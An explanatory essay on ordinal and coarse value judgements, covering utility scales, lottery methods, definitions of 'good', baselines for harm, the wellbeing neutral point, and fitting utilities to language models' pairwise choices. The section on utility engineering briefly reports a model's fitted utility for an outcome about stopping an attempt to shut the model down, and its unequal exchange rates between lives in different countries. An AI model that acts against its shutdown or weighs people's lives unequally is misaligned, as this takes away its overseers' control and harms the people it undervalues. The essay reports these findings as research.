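# Coarse and ordinal value judgements in machine ethics and preference learning

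## What does a ranking say, and what does it leave out?

Many value judgements are ordinal. They rank outcomes without giving cardinal information, which is information about how much better one outcome is than another. For example, a person may be sure that a slow recovery from illness is better than none but have no idea how much better. A coarse judgement sorts outcomes into a few classes, such as good, neutral and bad, and does not distinguish between outcomes within a class. It does not have to include cardinal information either.

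Philosophers have long asked what "better" and "good" mean, and economists have asked how far a theory of choice can go without measuring how much better one option is than another. The same questions now come up in engineering. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to make machines act on moral standards, have to put values into a program, but people can seldom give exact numbers for those values. Companies that train language models collect human judgements of the models' answers, and a typical judgement only picks the better of two answers or marks a single answer as good or bad.

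A patient's treatment might have four possible outcomes: full recovery, slow recovery, no change, or getting worse. Almost anyone would rank them in that order. "No change" is the baseline against which the others count as better or worse.

### From a ranking to numbers

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, the relation "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of it. A person strictly prefers A to B if they consider A at least as good as B but don't consider B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they consider each at least as good as the other. According to the Encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006), the same logic seems to apply to claims that one outcome is better than another regardless of what anyone wants.

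A preference relation is a full ranking when it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The patient's four outcomes easily meet both conditions. Completeness is harder to meet in other cases, such as judging whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality does not require anyone to have a view on every such pair. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

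The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to swap it for C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she would always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already spent. The philosopher John Broome instead defends transitivity as part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin doubts transitivity because different features can matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might matter between two cars, safety between the next two, and beauty between the last pair.

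A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. When the set of outcomes is finite, a utility function can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. One way to build the function is to assign each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Getting worse then receives 1, no change 2, slow recovery 3 and full recovery 4.

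These numbers show only the order of preference. Hicks and Allen (1934) illustrate this in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* with five positions, each preferred to the one before. Someone could number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and a person's choices among the positions would give no reason to favour one series over another.

Ordinal utilities show only the order of outcomes, so comparing their averages can give different answers for the same ranking, depending on which numbers represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives an example. One pair of outcomes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. If the outcomes within each pair are equally likely, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. But 5 is the highest number, so raising it to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged. The averages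 are then 3 and 5, and the second pair looks better.

### Four kinds of information

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure sensation, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed a general way to work out what numbers mean, which was to look at which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry, rather than argue about whether something is "really" measurement.

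An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so we can change its numbers in any way that keeps larger numbers larger without losing information. An interval scale also records the sizes of differences, so we can only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add a constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can only multiply by a positive constant, as when we convert inches to feet.

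Value judgements often combine an order with a baseline, and this scheme has no separate place for that combination. The philosopher Christian List studied it for welfare in *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route*. The numbers may change in any way that preserves their order and keeps the baseline at zero. Every outcome then has a sign, plus above the baseline and minus below it.

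| Information | Changes to the numbers that leave it intact | A statement it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order alone | Any change that keeps higher numbers higher | A full recovery is better than a slow one |
| Order plus a baseline | Any such change that also keeps the baseline at 0 | A slow recovery is above the baseline; getting worse is below it |
| Sizes of differences (interval scale) | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Going from no change to slow recovery is a smaller gain than going from slow to full recovery |
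| Ratios (ratio scale) | Multiplying by a positive constant | A full recovery is worth ten times as much as a slow one |

How much the first two rows leave open becomes clear from two sets of utilities for the patient.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full recovery | 10 | 10 |
| Slow recovery | 1 | 9 |
| No change (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Getting worse | −1 | −100 |

Both columns have the same ranking and the same signs, but they describe very different values. In the first, a slow recovery is hardly better than no recovery and getting worse is a minor setback, while in the second, a slow recovery is nearly as good as a full one and getting worse is a disaster. Changing the unit and zero cannot turn one column into the other, because any such change that keeps 10 at 10 and 0 at 0 also keeps 1 at 1, and the second column has 9 there. A doctor who knows only the ranking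 and the baseline cannot tell which column is right, and will need that information as soon as a treatment carries a risk.

The rows of the table can't all be ordered from less to more informative, because a baseline and an interval scale provide different information. A baseline shows which outcomes are positive and which are negative, but not how large the differences between them are. An interval scale measures those differences but doesn't fix a zero point. For example, adding 100 to every value in the first column gives 110, 101, 100 and 99, which preserves the differences but removes the minus sign. Combining a baseline with an interval scale gives a ratio scale, where the value of an outcome is its distance from a fixed zero and one distance can be ten times another.

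Zero here means "no change", which may be a bad state for a patient who is already very ill. A plus sign therefore means "better than before", but not necessarily "good".

Strictly, an ordinal scale allows medians but not means. Stevens conceded that psychologists average ordinal scores all the time and often learn something from it, and he saw little use in forbidding it. The size of the error depends on how unequal the real steps are. For the patient, the upper step is 9 in one set of utilities and 1 in the other, so a doctor who numbered the outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and took averages could go badly wrong.

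### Why economists gave up amounts of pleasure

Nineteenth-century economists mostly took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Alfred Marshall, Léon Walras and Francis Edgeworth all treated it as something that anyone could measure in principle, given enough facts. Vilfredo Pareto broke with this view in the first years of the twentieth century, arguing that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure and that social scientists should therefore restrict themselves to comparisons. He also made a stronger point, which Hicks and Allen rated as highly as anything in his work. A person's scale of preferences can be worked out from a utility function, but many different utility functions fit the same scale. For example, if a function's values are all positive, its square fits the same choices.

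Hicks and Allen then rebuilt the theory of demand without using amounts of satisfaction. The older theory relied on marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good. They replaced it with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good would just make up for losing a little of another. A buyer is in balance when that rate equals the ratio of the two prices, and we don't need to know how much satisfaction either good brings.

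So order alone explains much of what people buy, but it is much less useful for risky choices. The standard rule for these is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that if utilities are only ordinal, which option has the highest expected utility will often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, and the rule cannot be justified.

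### Getting differences from lotteries

Frank Ramsey proposed a solution based on risk in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They looked at how a person ranks both outcomes and lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

In the patient's case, two outcomes get arbitrary numbers to fix the scale, say 0 for no change and 10 for full recovery. The patient then compares a guaranteed slow recovery with a treatment that brings full recovery with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The patient prefers the slow recovery when p is very low and the treatment when p is very high, and is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 9/10, the expected utility of the treatment is 9/10 × 10 + 1/10 × 0 = 9, so slow recovery must also have utility 9,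 as in the second set of utilities. If the patient is instead indifferent at 1/10, slow recovery has utility 1, as in the first set.

Getting worse lies below both fixed points, so the patient instead compares no change for certain with a gamble between full recovery and getting worse. If the patient is indifferent when the chance of full recovery is 10/11, then 10/11 × 10 + 1/11 × u = 0, where u is the utility of getting worse, so u = −100. If the patient is indifferent when that chance is 1/11, u = −1.

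Every judgement in this procedure is ordinal. The patient says only which of two options is better, or that they are equal, and never how much better one is. The amounts come from the patient having many more options to rank and being able to rank them finely enough to settle on 9/10 rather than 8/10.

There is an obvious worry about circularity, because the calculation assumes that the patient values a gamble at its expected utility. The reply in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is that all measurement of hidden quantities runs on some assumption of this sort, and that this one can fail. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when it holds. Preferences over lotteries fit some utility function, with only the unit and the zero left open, if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. (The proof also treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery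 with the same final chances.)

Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. Many people balk at that, but the same people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse. The French economist Maurice Allais famously found choices in which many people violate this condition. In a version with 100 tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 tickets worth $2,400 against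 33 worth $2,500. Many of the same people then choose the $2,500 option. Only the payout on the 66 tickets has changed, and in each choice it is the same under both options, so independence forbids the switch. The lottery method cannot find a consistent set of utilities for someone with these preferences.

Even where the method works, it is unclear what it measures. A patient who is indifferent between a certain slow recovery and a gamble with a 9/10 chance of a full one may think the two recoveries nearly as good as each other, or may just hate to gamble with health. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that Leonard Savage warned against confusing utilities derived from lotteries with the older idea of utility, which involves no risk. Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". On their view, there is no further amount of value left to measure. Anyone who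 disagrees needs a reason to believe that attitudes to risk reflect that amount.

### Fine rankings and coarse labels

A judgement can be very detailed without specifying how much better one outcome is than another. A strict ranking of a thousand outcomes places each one above or below every other, while the labels good, neutral and bad sort them into only three groups. If "good" just means "above the baseline", a full recovery and a slow one get the same label. A doctor choosing between a treatment certain to bring a full recovery and one certain to bring a slow recovery could use the ranking to decide, but not the labels.

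Unlike the labels, a ranking alone doesn't show which outcomes are better than the baseline. Even the best of the thousand outcomes might be worse than it. If we mark the baseline in the ranking, we can derive the three labels, but we can't recover the ranking from the labels.

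## When is an outcome good, and not only better than another?

Burning a thumb is better than burning a whole hand, but it is still bad. *Detaching Betterness From Value* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2023) uses this example to show that "better" does not imply "good". To call an outcome good, we need to compare it with something that is not itself bad. The baseline in the patient's ranking was "no change", but we could not have identified it from the ranking alone. Philosophers have looked for a baseline in the meaning of "good", and have also argued about which baseline to use when asking whether an act harmed someone.

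### Two definitions of "good"

In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan tried to define every other value term in terms of "better". He compared facts, such as the fact that a patient recovers, and left their consequences aside. On his definition, a thing is good if its existence is better than its non-existence, and bad if the reverse is true. G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that nobody can define "good". Brogan replied that this might be true of "better", but not of "good".

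In 1966, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa instead started with indifferent states of affairs, those that are neither better nor worse than their negations. For example, it may not matter whether a patient's bed is by the door. A state is good if it is better than some indifferent state, bad if some indifferent state is better than it, and neutral if it has the same value as an indifferent state. Gustafsson (2023) reports in *The possibility of undistinguishedness* that they described a good thing as one that "rates the world a plus".

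In symbols, with ≻ for "better than", ~ for "equal in value to" and ¬p for "p is not the case":

- Brogan: p is good if and only if p ≻ ¬p.
- Chisholm and Sosa: p is good if and only if p ≻ q for some q such that q ~ ¬q.

These definitions can give different results. Suppose Ann will recover fully if she doesn't recover slowly, and Ben's condition will get worse if it doesn't stay the same. The numbers below come from the patient's first set of utilities, and only their order matters.

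| State | Its value | Value of its negation | Brogan's definition | Chisholm and Sosa's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann recovers slowly | 1 | 10 | Bad | Good |
| Ben's condition stays the same | 0 | −1 | Good | Neutral |
| Ann's bed is by the door | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | Indifferent, and so neutral |

Brogan would not have accepted these numbers. He thought that all facts about non-existence have the same value, if they have any, so Ann's not recovering slowly can't be worth 10 just because something better would happen instead. If all negations do have the same value, the definitions agree about Ann and Ben. An indifferent state is as good as its negation, which is then as good as any other negation, so a state is better than its own negation exactly when it is better than an indifferent state.

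Some logics of preference also rule out the disagreement. Sören Halldén, whose 1957 book is the usual starting point for the subject, accepted contraposition, the rule that if p is better than q, then ¬q is better than ¬p. Ann's example breaks this rule, because her slow recovery is better than her bed being by the door, but her bed not being by the door (0) is not better than her not recovering slowly (10). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) also describes a rule from Nicholas Rescher, on which a negation has the same value with the opposite sign. Under that rule, both definitions of "good" mean "above zero".

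Chisholm and Sosa need something like contraposition for another reason. If one indifferent state could be better than another, the better one would count as good even though it is no better than its negation. Halldén showed that his rules prevent this. Suppose p and q are both indifferent and p is better than q. By contraposition, ¬q is better than ¬p. But ¬q is as good as q, and ¬p is as good as p, so q is better than p, which contradicts the assumption.

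So the two definitions give different results only when "not p" stands for whatever would happen instead of p. People often read it that way when they judge an action, which is why the disagreement recurs in the debate about harm.

### States with no value of their own

Chisholm and Sosa's definitions of good, bad and neutral all refer to an indifferent state, so they work only if at least one such state exists. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, points out that someone could consistently deny this and hold that every state is either better or worse than its negation. Under the definitions, nothing would then be good, bad or neutral. Chisholm and Sosa knew they needed the assumption, and Zimmerman grants it.

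He objects to what follows from it. Take an indifferent state q and any other state p. If p is better than q, then p is good, and if q is better than p, then p is bad. If neither is better, they have the same value by Chisholm and Sosa's definition, so p is neutral. Every state is therefore good, bad or neutral, and any theory on which some states have no value at all is false by definition.

Theories on which some states are neither good, bad nor neutral are quite reasonable. On a simple hedonism, the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, so "Smith is pleased with intensity 10 for 5 units of time" has a value of 50. "Smith is pleased with intensity 10" leaves out the duration, so its value can't be calculated. Calling this state neutral would be a mistake, since it can't occur without some pleasure occurring too. Similarly, someone who thinks that pleasure at another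 person's pain is bad may not want to call "Smith is pleased" good, bad or neutral until they know what Smith is pleased about.

Zimmerman repairs the definitions by saying that a state has value only if it is better or worse than at least one other state, and that two states have the same value only if both have value and neither is better. He leaves the other definitions unchanged. A state with no value of its own is "evaluatively incomplete". Brogan set a very similar condition 64 years earlier. He counted two things as equal in value only if each was better or worse than something.

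An incomplete state can still take on a value when it occurs. "Smith is pleased with intensity 10" has a derivative value of 50 if Smith's pleasure lasts 5 units of time, and 200 if it lasts 20. Derivative values also let us choose between incomplete states. Other things being equal, it is reasonable to promote "Jones is pleased with intensity 20" over "Smith is pleased with intensity 10", because Jones's pleasure will probably have the higher derivative value. "The patient's condition changes" covers both a full recovery and getting worse, so a doctor who has to label it good or bad should first ask which change it is.

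The repair conflicts with one of Chisholm's axioms, which says that if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r. If q is an incomplete state, nothing is better or worse than it, so both conditions hold even when p is far better than r. Zimmerman doesn't rebuild the logic to fix this, and he doesn't claim to prove that any particular state is incomplete.

Even after the repair, every state that has value is good, bad or neutral. Gustafsson thinks this is wrong too, if we can't weigh some kinds of value exactly against each other. If something neutral is made better in one way and worse in another, the result can be neither better than the original, nor worse, nor equally good. Such a result isn't good, because anything good is better than anything neutral. It isn't bad, because anything bad is worse than anything neutral, and it isn't neutral, because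 all neutral things are equally good. Gustafsson calls it "undistinguished". Many ordinary days seem to be like this. They are neither good nor bad, but some are slightly better than others, so they can't all be neutral.

Philosophers have not found a definition that avoids all such complaints. Erik Carlson proposed a newer definition of "good" in terms of "better", and said it would not rule out any reasonable theory of value. Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, argues that it does rule out some reasonable theories.

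### From "good" and "bad" back to "better"

Brogan thought that nobody could do the reverse and define "better" in terms of "good" and "bad". With those terms we can rank a good thing above an indifferent one, and an indifferent thing above a bad one, but we can't rank two good things or two bad things against each other. Saying that one has "more goodness" doesn't help, because that is another way of saying "better".

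In 1982 Johan van Benthem got around this problem by making the labels depend on the comparison. A slow recovery may be good when the only other outcome is getting worse, but not when the only other outcome is a full recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two definitions of "x is better than y" that use this idea, both of which look only at the pair x and y:

- Goodness-based: x is good in the pair, and y is not good.
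- Badness-based: y is bad in the pair, and x is not bad.

The goodness-based and badness-based definitions disagree when one member of the pair is neither good nor bad. Suppose a full recovery is good and a slow one is neither good nor bad next to it. Only the goodness-based definition makes the full recovery better, because the slow recovery isn't bad. If getting worse is bad and "no change" is neither good nor bad next to it, only the badness-based definition makes "no change" better. Sven Ove Hansson and Fenrong Liu proposed in 2014 that x is better than y if either definition is satisfied, which gives the right answer in both cases.

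Under their definition, two outcomes can each be better than the other only if an outcome is both good and bad in the same pair. The definition doesn't guarantee transitivity, though. The stamp collector in the money pump example could call the preferred stamp good and the other one bad in each pair, and her preferences would still form a cycle.

Unlike fixed labels, labels assigned afresh for every pair of outcomes can give us a ranking, because whoever assigns them is already comparing the outcomes. Four outcomes require six rounds of labelling. These labels also contain information that the ranking loses. If we know only that x is better than y, we can't tell whether x was good and y middling, or x middling and y bad.

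### One ranking, several baselines

Many philosophers think that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than in some baseline situation. They disagree about which baseline to use, and the choice can determine whether an act counts as a benefit or a harm.

*Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) discusses an example from Alastair Norcross. Norcross's father writes a will that leaves Norcross half of the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. For Norcross, the whole estate is better than half, and half is better than nothing. His father has harmed him if we compare the will with having no will, but has benefited him if we compare it with a will that cuts him out. The ranking and the amount he gets are the same in both comparisons.

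Any outcome between the best and the worst can switch in this way. Norcross concludes that there are no basic facts about which acts harm people, only comparative facts such as "this act left him worse off than that alternative, and better off than this other one". The conversation determines which alternative the act is compared with. Eggleston finds it strange that, on this view, a person could correctly call an act harmful one day and correctly deny it the next, without having learned anything new about the act.

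We can compare several baselines with one example. A patient has a disease that keeps getting worse, and a doctor prescribes a treatment that slows the decline. If this treatment had not been available, the doctor would have prescribed a newer drug. From best to worst, the relevant states are the patient's health on the newer drug, their health before treatment, the usual health of people at this stage of the disease, the patient's actual health after treatment, their health without treatment, and a life that is neither good nor bad to live.

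| Baseline | What it is here | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | Health before treatment | Harm |
| What would have happened otherwise | Health on the newer drug | Harm |
| Inaction | Health without treatment | Benefit |
| Normal expectation | Usual health at this stage | Harm |
| Neutral life | A life neither good nor bad to live | The patient's life is good |

The status quo is the easiest baseline to apply, since it doesn't require knowing what would have happened otherwise. But it implies that the treatment harmed this patient, which seems wrong. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, says this baseline mixes up the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and not just with how they were before.

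One response is to count only the worsening that the act itself causes. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a view of this kind, with a historical baseline. In Immerman's counterexample, you push a person out of the way of a car that is about to hit her, and she skins her knee. The push made her worse off than she was a moment before, but it also saved her life, so on the whole it did not harm her.

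This makes it natural to compare the act with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) states this view in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, which is roughly a world as much like ours as the event's absence allows. This is close to Brogan's definition, if "not p" stands for what would have happened instead of p. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) still describes such accounts as dominant.

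In a well-known objection, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes someone for annoying him. He has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have done something much worse. The victim would therefore have been worse off if Knight had not choked him, so the choking counts as a benefit. Some kind acts likewise count as harms, because a very kind person who hadn't done them would have done something even kinder. In the table, the treatment is a harm only because this doctor would otherwise have prescribed a better drug.

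Immerman says the trouble in Knight's case is that the baseline is itself a harm. A good baseline should be neutral, neither helping nor harming the person. He admits that this is circular as part of a definition of harm, but he uses it only as a test that a definition has to pass. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* (Thieme, 2024) proposes another repair, which gives a special role to the alternatives that are relevant in the situation.

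Immerman's own baseline is inaction, so Knight harmed his victim because the victim would have been better off if Knight had done nothing to him. Norcross has a counterexample to this too. An agent sits in front of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, and each lower button reduces it slightly more, down to button 0, which prevents it completely. She presses 99. She has benefited the victim compared with doing nothing, but Norcross thinks she has clearly harmed him. Eggleston disagrees. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that Immerman's account fails for a different reason, when someone does several things at once.

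Nobody in this argument doubts which button is best for the victim. The ranking alone shows that the person pressing the button should have pressed 0. She needs a baseline only if she follows a rule about harm, such as "never harm anyone". The choice of baseline then matters a lot, because a rule with inaction as its baseline would allow her to press 99.

A normal expectation can be what usually happens, or what people owe one another. If it is what usually happens, the standard falls when everyone gets poor care, and poor care no longer counts as harmful. If it is what people owe, the rule can require the doctor to give proper treatment even when a worse treatment would be better than none. But then we have to know what the doctor owes before we can say whether the patient was harmed, so we can't use the harm to explain the duty.

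A neutral life is a more fixed baseline, much like Chisholm and Sosa's indifferent states. Nebel, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017), describes a stretch of life as neutral if the person spends it unconscious, or in ways that are no better or worse than being unconscious. Finding this level in practice is a measurement problem. Even if we knew the level, we could not tell from it alone whether an act helped. A careless doctor could make a happy patient much less happy and still leave them with a good life.

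Some philosophers avoid baselines altogether. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin thinks a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. On her view, we don't need to compare it with an earlier state or with what would have happened otherwise.

### Where people put the baseline

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a baseline, which they called a reference point, and not as total wealth. The reference point is usually what people have now, but it can also be what they expected to have. For example, an unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the person has more money than before payday.

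In one experiment, they changed the reference point but kept the final outcomes the same. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds, then choose between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% chose the certain 500. They asked another group to imagine receiving 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69% chose the gamble. In both groups, the safe option leaves a person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Someone who looked only at the final amounts would make the same choice both times.

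The theory also includes loss aversion: a loss matters more to people than a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose Norcross's father leaves an estate of 100 and Norcross inherits half. If he expected nothing, he has gained 50, which has a value of about 31. If he expected everything, he has lost 50, which has a value of about −70.

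These are amounts, so the theory needs much more than a ranking and a baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires a ratio scale because it has a natural zero point. KTO, a method for training language models on labels of good and bad, takes its name and value function from Kahneman and Tversky's work.

Prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes, not which reference point they ought to use. If Norcross calls his half of the estate bad, he may only mean that he expected more. Anyone collecting such labels has to know what each person was comparing the outcome with, because two people can rank every outcome the same way and still disagree about which are bad.

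## Can the neutral point be measured?

A neutral life is only useful as a baseline if someone can identify it, and choices between outcomes don't show where it is. As with the patient's utilities, adding 100 to every number can remove a minus sign without changing the ranking. So we could know all of a person's choices and still not know whether the outcomes were all good, all bad or a mixture. Choices between lotteries don't help either. Each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, so adding 100 to every outcome's utility adds 100 to every lottery's expected utility, without changing their ranking.

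### Questions that depend on the zero

A question can reveal the zero point only if adding a constant to every utility would change the answer. One such question asks someone to compare an outcome with its absence, as Brogan's definition of "good" does. If "nothing happens" stays at zero and a large enough constant is added to everything else, a bad outcome will rank above nothing, which contradicts the person's answer. The hard part is describing the absence. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that language models do not report pain states that researchers inject, offers a model two buttons. One relieves the model's pain, and the other represents nothing happening by flipping a switch that isn't connected to anything.

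We can also ask whether someone would end an experience if they could. Their answer compares the experience with what they expect to do next, so it locates the neutral point only if they expect that to be neutral. For example, a guest may leave a pleasant party because a better one is going on next door.

Comparing bundles of outcomes can also help locate the neutral point. Suppose a concert is worth 3, a toothache is worth −2, and the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts. Adding 5 to each gives 8 and 3, so the concert still ranks above the toothache. With the original numbers, the concert and the toothache together are worth 1, which is less than the concert alone. With the new numbers, they are worth 11, which is more than the concert's 8. A preference for the concert without the toothache therefore rules out the new numbers. The comparison changes because the 5 is added twice for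 the pair but only once for the concert alone.

The method fails if the parts of a bundle affect each other. For example, someone who turns down a second dinner on the same evening does not think dinners are bad.

### Asking people

The Happier Lives Institute compares charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. Its unit is the WELLBY, which is one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. To count the WELLBYs from saving a life, the institute needs to know how far above neutral the person's extra years will be. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the usual formula:

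Wellbeing gained = Σ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + G × NR

Here Wₜ is the person's wellbeing in year t, N is the neutral point, and δ is a discount for uncertainty about the future. The sum runs over the years gained. G is the grief that each of NR other people avoids.

If we ignore discounting and grief, 30 more years at 7 out of 10 are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 5, and 150 with a neutral point of 2. If the same money could instead raise the wellbeing of 100 people by one point for a year, that would be worth 100 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point is, because these people are alive either way. So a charity should improve lives if the neutral point is 5 and save the life if it is 2. The two options are worth the same when the neutral point is about 3.67.

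Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates of the neutral point. The last column below applies each one to the same 30 years.

| What the researchers asked about | Sample | Neutral point | WELLBYs from 30 years at 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The level that is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 193 |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | 172 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 | 150 |
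| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | 138 |
| The level at which people would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 | 135 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 | 134 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 | 51 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | 29 |

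Saving the life is worth more than the 100 WELLBYs in six rows and less in two. Much of the disagreement comes from the questions. People give higher numbers when asked about neutral wellbeing than when asked about death or whether life is worth living. The 1.26 and the 5.30 come from the same pilot survey, on the same life-satisfaction scale. Some of the other surveys used a scale from 0 to 100 that mixed pain, unhappiness and pleasure.

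The mean of the eight estimates is 2.82, or 2.58 if we weight them by sample size. The two policy questions, which belong to one survey, make up about 88% of that weight. An average may not make sense, because the questions probably aren't all rough measures of the same thing. For example, a person can be dissatisfied with life and still want to go on living.

UK Treasury guidance cites the estimate of 2.00. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it because the study behind it is small and unpublished, and because its method of trading length of life against quality may not suit a wellbeing scale. They recommend that analysts show how their results change with different neutral points.

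Theory doesn't settle the number either. The middle of the scale, 5, seems natural for someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that extending life would be bad for the many people around the world who report less than 5. A neutral point of 0 avoids this, but it implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. Any number in between avoids both extremes, but there is no clear reason to pick one over another.

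Dupret and Plant suggest that the answer may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the neutral point should be where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, which could well be 5 on a happiness scale. If wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to decide where their own life stops being worth continuing. The two neutral points could both be correct on their own scales, since people who choose 2 for life satisfaction may think that someone that dissatisfied would be, on average, neither happy nor unhappy.

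### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, which would exhaust a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

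They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns the scaled gap into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the chance is about 76%. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to learn from human comparisons, also depends only on the gap between two scores. The fit gives more than a ranking, because a 99% preference suggests a larger gap than a 60% preference. But the zero is still missing. Means of 102 and 101 also give 76%.

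Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes and 23 models. Comparing every pair would have taken 124,750 comparisons for each model, so they picked about 9,000 that were likely to be informative. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fit, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models generally gave more consistent answers.

A negative number in these utilities means that an outcome is low on a scale with an arbitrary zero, not that the model would rather avoid it. In one illustration, three of five outcomes have negative utilities, but only one of the five, translating legal documents for three hours, is a chore. The others are a coffee mug, $5,000, stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and the discovery of a new particle.

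Some results don't require a known neutral point. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for lives in another by finding the numbers at which the two utilities were equal, and adding a constant to both utilities leaves them equal. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Researchers can also simply choose a zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) sets "no change" to 0 so that utilities from different deployment contexts have a common reference point. As with the patient's baseline, a positive number then means only "better than no change".

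### "AI Wellbeing" and its zero point

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a point that separates a model's good experiences from its bad ones. They studied "functional wellbeing", the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They take no position on whether models feel anything.

The study covered 56 models. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, explains that the researchers gave models pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter or helping a user invent an insurance claim, and fitted utilities to the models' choices. They compared three measures: experienced utility, decision utility and the model's own ratings. In psychology, experienced utility is how good an experience is while it lasts, and decision utility is how much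 weight it gets in a choice. The correlations between the measures rose with model size.

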